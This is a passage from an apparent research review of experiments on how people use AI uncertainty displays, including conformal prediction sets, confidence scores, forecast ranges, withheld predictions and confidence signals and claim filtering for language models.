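Zhang and colleagues did not vary set size separately from the photographs. On hard ordinary photographs, people given prediction sets were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 53% of the time when they averaged about 51. The longer lists may have made the task harder, but the photographs that produced them may also have been harder to recognise. The comparison between displays is fairer because people were randomly assigned to a display and labelled photographs from the same collection.

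Each column of accuracy figures in the table comes from only ten photographs. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between photographs, so its intervals, roughly 5 points either way, are too narrow for predicting results with other photographs. The high coverage was also partly luck, since the calibration set contained only ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage of corrupted photographs was still usually around 80%, because the sets grew much larger.

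After the task, participants said how much they would pay to have the same display for another 16 photographs. They offered an average of $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.70 for the top label. Compared with no prediction, these displays had raised the average bonus by $0.98, $0.88 and $0.86. People therefore offered about twice what each display had added to the average bonus, although the question was hypothetical and the answers varied widely. They did not offer the most for sets, even though sets had raised the average bonus the most.

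Of the participants with sets, 39% said they looked at the labels first and then judged them, while 23% said they formed their own idea and checked it against the set, one of the strategies that Hullman and colleagues formalised. Another 10% said they consulted the set only when they had no idea what the picture showed. Whatever their strategy, many participants with sets took all their answers from them, 90% on ordinary photographs and 48% on corrupted ones. Among participants shown the top ten labels, the figures were 95% and 25%.

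### When people must choose from the set

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people do better when they must choose their answer from the set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

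The researchers prepared every set that conformal prediction could produce for each photograph at different coverage targets. In the strict version, participants had to choose a label from the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose any label. If the set was empty, participants in both versions could choose any label.

The strict version led to higher accuracy across the whole range of coverage targets that gave competitive results. It makes a correct answer impossible whenever a non-empty set lacks the true label, but it can still raise accuracy overall. Suppose that, in 100 cases with a free choice, people choose a label outside the set 7 times. In 2 of those cases the set lacks the true label and they choose correctly, and in the other 5 the set contains the true label, so they are wrong. Restricting them to the set would lose the 2 correct answers, but their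 accuracy would still rise if they then chose the true label in at least 3 of the other 5 cases.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result by comparing two counts from the lenient version, in which people could answer outside the prediction set. People gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one more often than they gave the right answer when the set lacked it. But some of those wrong answers were probably also in the set, and restricting people to the set would not have prevented them, so the counts do not fully explain the advantage of the restriction.

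Participants and the classifier were given the same pictures, so participants had little information that the classifier lacked. A doctor who had more could become less accurate if she had to choose from the prediction set.

The same experiment provides better evidence about set size than Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because people saw the same photographs with sets of many sizes. When the set contained the true label, people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on the easiest photographs. This evidence is imperfect because a small set can contain the true label only if the classifier ranks that label highly.

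Restricting people's choices can also help when they make a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-control game. An AI agent narrowed the actions available to the player, and an algorithm learned how much to narrow them. Players with this support did about 30% better than those without it and over 2% better than the agent playing alone. The options were actions rather than possible answers, so this is evidence for restricting choices in general more than for conformal prediction.

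The approach may also work with several experts. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses a conformal set to decide whose votes to count. For each image, it keeps the experts whose first answer is in the set and whose past answers show that they are reliable for the label that the group's answers best support. These experts then choose a label from the set, and the majority decides.

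In simulations using ordinary photographs with ten possible labels, this method with five experts was right 98.1% to 98.5% of the time, depending on the classifier. An earlier method with one expert and a conformal set was right 96.6% to 97.7% of the time. The researchers used people's recorded answers to estimate how often they confused one label with another, then simulated their choices from a set. They also assumed that the experts made independent mistakes, which is unlikely for doctors with the same training.

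### Cases where the set does harm

Restricting people to the labels in a prediction set can raise their average accuracy while causing errors they would not have made alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm. Suppose people would be right in 76 of 100 cases without help. The set lacks the true label in 10 cases, including 4 they would have got right. If the set also leads them to the right answer in 13 cases they would have got wrong, their accuracy rises to 85%, but the harm rate is 4%. A hospital might consider those 4 errors worse than the others because its own software caused them.

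Nobody can observe this harm directly, because a person can't see the same case for the first time both with and without the set. Straitouri and colleagues therefore assume that anyone who picks the true label from a longer set would also pick it from any shorter set that still contains it. Under this assumption, the harm rate is the share of cases in which the person would be right without the set but the set lacks the true label. Developers can estimate this rate from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

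They applied the method to the 194,407 answers and to an older collection of unaided answers from 145 people. Every threshold that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the thresholds with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% harm limit. The researchers also developed a way to choose thresholds that keep average harm below a chosen limit, using a method closely related to conformal prediction. It usually succeeded in their tests, but was often more cautious than necessary.

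The estimates depend on an assumption that no experiment can test. A weaker assumption, that shorter sets help on average, can be tested and seems to hold for these photographs, but it gives only a lower and an upper bound on the harm, and these are often far apart.

Free choice doesn't prevent harm either. On some photographs, Zhang and colleagues' participants did worse with the top ten labels than with no prediction. But people can still overrule the set, so the harm depends on how well they recognise its mistakes.

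### Equal coverage and unequal benefits

Earlier sections discussed using separate thresholds to give every group of patients the same coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people's decisions. They recruited 600 people for three tasks: recognising occupations in photographs, occupations in short biographies, and emotions in recorded speech. The groups were the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants.

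For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw ordinary conformal sets with 90% coverage overall, and 50 saw sets with a separate threshold for each group. Another 50 saw sets of varying size from a non-conformal method. The researchers measured the benefit to each group as an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with sets divided by the odds without them. The last two columns of the table show the highest odds ratio of any group divided by the lowest, so 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

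| Task and groups | Gap in average set size, ordinary sets | Gap in average set size, equal coverage | Ratio of benefits, ordinary sets | Ratio of benefits, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Speech, by gender | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. It raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, though the fall was not statistically significant. If participants were right 60% of the time without help, they would be right about 67% of the time for younger people and 58% for older people.

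The likely reason is set size. When a model is less accurate for one group, ordinary conformal sets tend to have lower coverage for that group. Using a separate threshold for each group raises that coverage by adding labels to the group's sets, while the other group's sets become shorter. Shorter sets are more helpful, so the group for which the model already works well gains most. Across the tasks and methods, differences in benefit closely followed differences in set size and in how often a group got a single-label set, but had no clear relation to differences in coverage.

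The size of these effects is uncertain. The ratio compares the groups that gained most and least, so it can never be below 1, and chance alone would usually push it higher, especially for the photographs, which had four groups. However, the researchers predicted before the trial that equal coverage would increase the ratio, and it did in every task.

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more methods by having language models make the decisions instead of people. They again found that separate thresholds for each group led to less equal benefits than ordinary conformal sets, and that more equal set sizes went with more equal benefits. They favour a method that calibrates separately for clusters of similarly difficult labels but uses the same thresholds for every group of people. Language models may not respond to sets as people do, even if both produce the same ranking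 of two methods, so this result needs confirmation in a trial with people.

Both teams recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead of equal coverage. But a developer could equalize the sizes by adding useless labels to the smaller sets. Even if prediction sets helped every group equally, existing differences in accuracy would remain, so a hospital would still have to check how often doctors reach the right decision for each group.

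### Comparisons that remain untested

The trials give good reason to expect that short sets from an accurate model will help people label things correctly. They are much weaker evidence on whether a set is the best way to present that model's uncertainty. None compared sets to calibrated probabilities for every label. Zhang and colleagues came closest with their list of ten softmax scores, but their sets differed from that list in length and had no scores. A set with scores might have done better than either.

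They also provide little evidence that the coverage guarantee itself helps. The most relevant test is the fairness trial, which included non-conformal sets made by a method called average-k. This method includes every label above a score cut-off chosen to give a certain average set size. It has no conformal guarantee, but the researchers adjusted it to reach about 90% coverage on held-out data, and participants saw a coverage figure with either kind of set. For speech, the odds ratios were 1.32 and 1.30 with average-k and 1.34 and 1.36 with ordinary conformal sets. Average-k helped more with women's biographies, and conformal sets helped more with men's biographies. Participants may have benefited mainly from short lists whose length reflected the model's uncertainty, whichever method produced them. Developers might still prefer the conformal method because it lets them set the coverage in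 advance.

No group in these trials saw the disagreement within an ensemble, a range of probabilities or a verbal hedge, and no group used a system that withheld only its most uncertain predictions. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that withholding these predictions is worth testing, since people labelled the hardest group of corrupted photographs as well without a prediction as with a set of 91 labels. The software would have to recognise such photographs before showing anything.

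The labelling tasks also treated all mistakes as equally bad and offered no safe alternative such as a referral. Adding that option could change how two displays compare, as in the earlier example with three types of patient. Hullman and colleagues suggest comparing people's performance with what different strategies for using sets would achieve, and studying how changes in the decision affect the strategies people use.

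None of the labelling trials recruited clinicians or tested ranges for numerical forecasts. A teledermatology study by Jain and colleagues (2021) is closer to the telehealth doctor's situation. According to Straitouri and colleagues, doctors and nurses using a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. They describe the tool's output as prediction sets but do not say it was conformal, so the result is better evidence for giving clinicians a list of possible conditions than for any particular way of producing one. Trials with specialists would be expensive, since Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez spent £7,150 on their experiment even with participants earning £9 an hour.

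## What happened when people saw confidence scores, forecast ranges or no prediction at all?

Experiments on other displays are harder to compare than the trials of prediction sets because they measured different outcomes. Some measured decision quality, such as how many patients got the right treatment. Others measured how much people relied on the model, how much they said they trusted it, or how confident they felt in their own choices. A change in one of these outcomes doesn't imply a change in another. Relying more on a model can improve or worsen decisions, depending on whether the model is right, and people can feel more confident without choosing any better.

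### Confidence scores

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The system was actually a script that correctly answered 10 of the 20 puzzles, so copying it every time would have given 50% accuracy, about twice what people had achieved alone in a pilot.

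The main outcome was decision quality. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the researchers classed the confidence as calibrated, and by 2 points where they classed it as miscalibrated. Unusually, they applied these terms to single answers. Confidence was calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. In the usual sense, a system that gives ten answers 80% confidence and gets eight of them right is perfectly calibrated. Under this experiment's definition, that high confidence would be calibrated for the eight right answers and miscalibrated for the two wrong ones.

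The experiment therefore came closer to testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* describes calibration as largely separate from a model's ability to detect its own errors.

On the "calibrated" puzzles, the highly confident advice was always right, which no real model can ensure. Over all 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the AI's confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one only eight times, hardly better than chance. Nobody told the participants this, and they treated the confidence statements as informative. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they usually ended with the right answer if its confidence was high and a wrong one if it was low. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they usually kept their answer,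 but they gave it up more often if the AI's confidence was high.

This is good evidence that people follow the confidence they see. It doesn't show how much calibrating a real model's scores would improve their decisions. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87. Ratings differed much less by whether the confidence matched the answer, averaging 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't. If a clinic asked its doctors how useful they found a model, their answers might therefore depend more on how confident its output looked than on how well its scores identified errors.

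People can also adjust their reliance sensibly without becoming more accurate. In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, described by Fregosi and colleagues, people were more likely to trust predictions with scores above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%, but the scores did not make their decisions with the AI more accurate. One possible reason is that a low score is useful only if the person can do better than the model in those cases. Suppose a model and a doctor are each right in 55% of the cases where the model's score is low. If the doctor can't tell which of them is right in a particular case, using her own answers instead of the model's won't make her more accurate.

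The format of a score can also affect reliance. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared ways of presenting a model's uncertainty in a skin cancer screening task. One was a calibrated frequency, such as "the model is right in 8 of 10 similar cases." With this format, people matched their reliance to the model's confidence more closely, switching to its suggestion more often when its confidence was higher. But showing uncertainty did not reduce over-reliance, measured by whether people switched to the model's suggestion when it was wrong.

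### Exaggerating on purpose

In 2022, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued for exaggerating a model's confidence scores to compensate when people give them too little weight. Fregosi and colleagues report that the three researchers showed that making an AI system appear more confident than it is can sometimes make people more accurate and more confident.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of a disease, and a calibrated model gives 80%. Her own estimate adds no information to the model's, so she should adopt 80%, but she moves only halfway, to 65%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 70%, she wrongly leaves the patient untreated. If the display showed 95% instead, she would move to 72.5% and treat the patient.

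The same display would harm a colleague who takes scores literally. If he is considering a riskier treatment that is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 90%, he would treat on seeing 95%, although the true probability is 80%. The first doctor might also discount the scores further once she noticed that only 80% of patients with a score of 95% had the disease. The right amount of exaggeration therefore depends on the user and may change as people learn. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggeration could increase both over-reliance and under-reliance in high-stakes work. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because its mismatched labels were not meant to correct how people use scores.

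### Ranges and the decision to act

Electricity companies in wildfire-prone areas sometimes switch off power lines when strong winds could blow trees into them. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, turned this decision into an online task for members of the public. Each chart showed the forecast wind speed for the next hour with a 50% interval, and people decided whether to leave a circuit on. A correct choice earned 5 cents, and switching off always cost 2 cents. Leaving the circuit on when the wind went above 50 miles per hour cost 10 cents.

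With these payments, switching off is worthwhile when the chance of such a wind is above 35%. In the first experiment, 296 people each saw 36 charts. Some charts had a caption saying the forecasters' confidence was low or high, and others had none. The table gives the expected payment for each choice and the effect of the low-confidence caption compared with no caption.

| Chance of wind above 50 mph | Leave on | Switch off | Effect of low-confidence caption |
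|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.25 cents | −1.75 cents | No clear change |
| 25% | 1.25 cents | −0.75 cents | More people switched off |
| 50% | −2.50 cents | 0.50 cents | Fewer people switched off |
| 75% | −6.25 cents | 1.75 cents | Fewer people switched off |

The researchers set the outcomes to match the forecast chances, so the caption tended to move people towards the choice that paid less. The high-confidence caption made little difference, except that it led slightly more people to switch off when the chance was 95%.

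It is less clear that people were wrong to respond this way, since low confidence in a real forecast may be well founded. Someone who distrusts a forecast might reasonably move its probability towards what she expected before seeing it. She would then switch the circuit off at a forecast of 25% only if she had initially expected more than 35%, and leave it on at a forecast of 50% only if she had expected less than 35%. This adjustment therefore can't explain both changes in one person, though it could explain them across people with different expectations. The caption may also have made choices more haphazard. Fygenson and colleagues interpret the results as showing that low confidence made people less certain what to do, and they leave open how much it should rationally affect the decision.

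Two further experiments, with 314 and 312 people, tested other ways of showing the forecasters' confidence. Colours had much the same effect as text, whether they appeared in an icon below the chart or on the interval itself. Transparent icons and a dark blur around the interval made the difference between low and high confidence larger when the risk was low and smaller when the risk was high. The effects of "medium" confidence did not differ consistently from those of high confidence, so a medium level may not be worth adding.

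The width of the interval can matter as much as any caption. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier research on a similar task in which people acted more cautiously when they saw a 95% interval instead of a 50% one. A likely reason is that people act whenever the interval crosses the 50 mph line. A 50% interval leaves a quarter of the probability above its upper end, so people would act whenever the chance of exceeding 50 mph is above 25%. With a 95% interval, they would act at any chance above 2.5%, far below the best threshold of 35%. A conformal range would create the same problem, because its developers choose the coverage level and may not know the user's threshold.

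A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as, for example, 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance, so the designer does not have to choose a level. In the wind task, a person could count the dots above 50 mph and switch off if there were more than seven. Someone with a different threshold would use a different number. Fygenson and colleagues list dotplots among the effective ways to show uncertainty about a single quantity, citing research on bus arrival times. They used intervals in their own charts partly because a simpler display leaves more room for other information.

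### A forecast that made planners less confident

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested forecast ranges with 12 hospital shift planners and four nurses. The software predicted staff absences and patients' need for care over the next 30 days. Participants used three versions: a forecast line alone, the line with a shaded 95% band, and the line and band with a comparison of last month's forecasts and what had happened.

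After each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. They also answered questions by naming days on the chart. The table gives their average scores on these questions, where 1 means they named all the right days and no others.

| Measure | Line only | With band | With band and past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
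| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days with the lowest need for care | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Days when the need for care is least uncertain | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Days when absences are most uncertain | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

People were significantly less confident with the band than without it, but about as good at finding the days that needed action. Many misread the band. When asked for the most uncertain day, they often chose the day when the band reached its highest point instead of the day when it was widest. An explanatory note did not prevent this mistake. Of 44 comments about the uncertainty display, 23 were negative and five were positive. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty, while another would have planned extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

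Lower confidence can be appropriate. A planner who sees that a forecast is unreliable should feel less sure of it, and may be right to keep a nurse in reserve. But confidence had no significant association with performance, so the drop doesn't show that people had become better at judging when they might be wrong. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate association.

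The test also left little room for the band to improve decisions, because the software already highlighted the days that needed action. Scores on that question were close to the maximum even without a band. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the study can't show how planners would respond to the ranges a real model produces. The version with last month's record was always shown last, so its higher confidence score may partly reflect practice. One participant mentioned feeling a little more confident by the third time.

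Ranges do not always make people more doubtful. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an earnings tool in their ordinary work. Drivers who got ranged estimates reported more trust before using the tool than a comparison group did (average scores of 4.18 and 3.34). Trust during use is harder to interpret, because drivers who stopped trusting the tool may have dropped out instead of reporting low trust. The range may have suited these drivers because it described possible earnings directly, without any probabilities to interpret.

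There is much less evidence on showing people how much the models in an ensemble disagree. The closest comparison is with charts that show several separate forecasts. According to Fygenson and colleagues, people trusted these less than summary displays, though summaries can also lead people to treat a forecast as certain. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 members of the public used a house-price model with and without uncertainty information. The information seemed to make them think more analytically and reduce their overreliance on the model. The study was small and qualitative, so it is better evidence of how people reasoned than of how much their decisions improved.

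### When the model withholds its prediction

Researchers often estimate the benefit of selective prediction by combining a model's answers with answers that people gave without AI. This assumes that people who know a model has withheld its prediction decide as they would without a model. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians.

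Each clinician assessed nine cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of the three, and each condition had a standard treatment. The clinicians assessed the first three cases without the model. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the model's score for every condition. The remaining 134 sometimes saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a score. Before starting, this second group had to show they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

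The researchers used the known diagnoses, not the model's uncertainty, to decide which scores to withhold. They picked 28 predictions that were right only 10% of the time on average. The table gives treatment decisions for those predictions.

| Outcome | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who didn't need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
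| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level without AI. It did not reduce missed treatments, which were about a third more common than when clinicians worked alone. Overall accuracy partly hides this increase. It was between the levels without AI and with wrong predictions, and was not significantly different, statistically, from the level without AI. The paper's abstract also gives accuracy figures of 66% without AI, 56% with wrong predictions and 64% with predictions withheld, which suggest a nearly full recovery.

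How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of error is. Compared with showing the wrong predictions, withholding them prevents 14 unnecessary treatments per 100 patients who don't need treatment and adds one missed treatment per 100 who do. By these estimates, if half of patients need treatment, withholding is better unless a missed treatment is more than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary one. But clinicians with no AI made fewer errors of both kinds than those whose AI predictions were withheld, so the system is worth having only if the predictions it still shows help enough to make up for this. Those other 107 predictions were right 91% of the time on average, but the main analysis did not cover them.

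The clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, despite the check on their understanding. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with AI may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in age, gender and role, and the study was too small for a formal comparison.

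The order of the cases could also explain some of the increase, because clinicians always did the unaided cases first. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups that later used the model. Tiredness or a change of pace might have contributed, though neither would easily explain why unnecessary treatments rose in only one group. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random.

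Choosing the predictions by their known errors probably made withholding look better than it would in practice. A real system would hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones. In the wildlife project below, a rule based on the model's own scores withheld some of its predictions, and about 58% of those were correct. Hiding predictions like those would prevent far less harm than hiding predictions that are right 10% of the time.

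### A message that helped

An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found that telling people that a prediction had been withheld improved their decisions. The 198 participants judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers averaged an ensemble's output into one score and withheld predictions whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range. They tested people only on images in that range and chose them so that the model classified half correctly.

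Each person saw 80 images, 20 with each of four kinds of message. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had deferred. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people who knew the model had deferred expected a difficult image and concentrated harder.

The predictions did harm because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same images. Without a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. They would therefore have agreed with many of the correct predictions anyway, while wrong predictions could change more of their answers. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was correct and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

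These results do not contradict the clinical experiment, but they make it hard to predict what withholding predictions will do elsewhere. The people looking at photographs answered one question and saw either a prediction or none, while the clinicians considered three conditions and sometimes saw scores for only some of them. The participants, tasks and errors also differed. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

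Selective prediction can also save people time, even if it doesn't improve accuracy on the withheld cases. The wildlife system withheld only 1% of images, so a gain of 3.5 percentage points on those images would raise overall accuracy by 0.035 points. But people would have to check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which the researchers estimate would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. Counting only correct answers would leave out this saved time, which is most of the benefit.

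### Different displays for different kinds of uncertainty

A system could also display different information depending on the source of its uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about a hypothetical AI agent that prescribes drugs and passes uncertain cases to a person. In one scenario the uncertainty was aleatoric, because the evidence supported several treatments without clearly favouring any, and in the other it was epistemic, because the agent had data on too few similar patients.

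| What clinicians wanted to see | Aleatoric case | Epistemic case |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The clinicians clearly thought that the source of uncertainty should affect the display. They agreed less on how to handle epistemic uncertainty, since more than a third still wanted to see the options. LaRocco and colleagues argue that the agent should show no recommendation in such cases, because clinicians might follow one that has no sound basis.

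The survey measured preferences, so it does not show which display would lead to better prescriptions. The respiratory failure experiment is a reason for caution, because clinicians missed more treatments when the model withheld its predictions than when they worked without the model. Matching the display to the source of uncertainty also requires a model that can identify that source, and the methods Sørensen and colleagues tested on sleep recordings did not do so reliably. If a model misidentified the source, a clinician might get a list of treatments for a patient unlike any in the model's data, or no help with a familiar choice between two good drugs.

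## How do people respond when a language model expresses uncertainty?

Classifiers and forecasts give answers in a fixed form, but a language model, which writes text in reply to a question, does not. Suppose a doctor asks one what to tell a patient with ringworm. The reply makes four claims: ringworm is a fungal infection, an antifungal cream usually clears it, treatment takes two to four weeks, and the infection isn't contagious. The first three are right and the fourth is wrong.

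A language model has no fixed list of possible replies, so developers have no set of labels to assign probabilities to. The same advice can also be worded in countless ways. And "the probability that the answer is correct" has no clear meaning when only part of the answer is correct.

### Estimating uncertainty in free text

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, developers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, much as they would a classifier's scores. In free text, they can multiply or average the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, but the result applies only to that exact wording. Suppose the doctor asks which condition fits a description, and the model gives 40% to "ringworm", 35% to "tinea corporis" and 25% to "eczema". Tinea corporis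 is the medical name for ringworm, so that diagnosis has a probability of 75%, even though neither name has more than 40%.

Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before calculating the entropy of the groups. A second model usually decides which answers mean the same thing. If seven of ten answers mean ringworm, two mean eczema and one means psoriasis, the semantic entropy is

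−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits

Without grouping answers by meaning, ten different wordings would give an entropy of 3.32 bits even if they all meant ringworm. Ten answers in groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would give 1.36 bits, although the largest group still has 70% of the answers. But a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. The method also requires the model to generate ten times as much text, and a long reply must first be split into claims.

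The simplest method is to have the model include its confidence in its answer, either as a percentage or with a hedge such as "probably". This takes only one answer and doesn't require token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The stated confidence isn't guaranteed to match the model's accuracy.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to free text in 2024. Their method removes doubtful claims from an answer, using a threshold from past answers:

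1. Collect some questions and the model's answers, and break each answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim by how well supported it seems, and have someone label it true or false.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none. Keeping only the claims above that score would leave nothing false.
4. Choose a threshold from these recorded scores with the rank rule of split conformal prediction. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above it.

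Suppose nine past answers have recorded scores of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. In the reply about ringworm, the claims score 0.97 (fungal infection), 0.90 (cream clears it), 0.80 (two to four weeks) and 0.40 (not contagious).

| Target | Threshold | Claims that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | Fungal infection, cream clears it, two to four weeks |
| 80% | 0.85 | Fungal infection, cream clears it |
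| 90% | 0.95 | Fungal infection |
| 95% | none | None |

If new questions are exchangeable with the old ones, at least 80% of answers filtered at the 80% target will contain no false claim. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average across questions, so it does not apply to this reply in particular. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes work by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to subgroups of questions.

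Filtering makes an answer safer by removing claims, unlike a prediction set, which becomes safer as it grows. An empty answer contains nothing false, so researchers judge a filter by how many claims it keeps while meeting its target, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains. In an example from *IntroConformal* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of three baseball players in six claims. With a threshold of 0.940, the filter removed both false claims, which scored 0.619 and 0.882, and kept all four true ones, which scored from 0.947 to 0.972.

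Claims can also depend on one another. If a filter removes a step from an argument, the conclusion may no longer make sense. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that represents these dependencies as a graph and preserves the reasoning. However, the method requires the true dependencies, which developers often don't know.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filtering with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.x, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families. The models wrote biographies, solved mathematics problems and answered search queries using supplied reference material. At high factuality targets, filtering often left answers empty or too thin to be useful. The guarantee also failed, especially in mathematics, when the researchers set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B.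 A clinic that switched language models would therefore need to recalibrate its filter.

The share of answers with no false claims also fell below the target when the researchers inserted plausible false claims into the test answers. Adding enough such claims to the calibration data restored the target rate but left many more answers empty. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. Small models that check whether a reference text supports a claim matched or outperformed language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

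### How well the signals track errors

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared several confidence signals on 23 versions of open models from the Qwen3.5, Aya Expanse, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM families. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples and then hedges, which the researchers converted to numbers based on how readers understood them. The percentages the models stated were the worst calibrated.

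Multiple-choice questions suit token probabilities unusually well. In a smaller test without answer options, the calibration error was 0.54 for token probabilities and 0.49 for hedges. These errors are too large for a doctor to use either as a probability. The researchers suggest that token probabilities in free text measure fluency more than correctness.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found that GPT-4.1's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities. The model had to identify which of 24 puzzle pieces a person was describing. It was right 53% of the time, but the token probabilities of its choices averaged 97%. When asked separately for a probability for every piece, it gave the chosen piece 55% on average, and the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15.

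Training may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Terranova and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved that of stated confidence. The researchers also asked for confidence in different forms, a single percentage in one study and a whole distribution in the other.

Better calibration barely helped identify which of GPT-4.1's choices were wrong. A random correct choice had a higher stated probability than a random wrong one 65% of the time, compared with 64% for token probabilities and 50% for guessing. Poelitz and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All three models expressed more uncertainty when instructions were vague, but hardly any more when the board contained look-alike pieces, even though these sharply increased errors. The models also seldom asked for clarification. When they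 were given the board as an image, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

Context can affect whether a model mentions uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user's wording was anxious. People may most need the probabilities in those cases.

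### What readers infer from a hedge

Even if a hedge matches the model's confidence, readers may take it to mean something else. Terranova and colleagues asked ten people per language to read 80 answers with different degrees of hedging and give the lowest and highest confidence that the model seemed to have in each answer. The average range in English was 39% to 61%. The average width of the range varied from 22 percentage points in Italian to 29 in Hindi.

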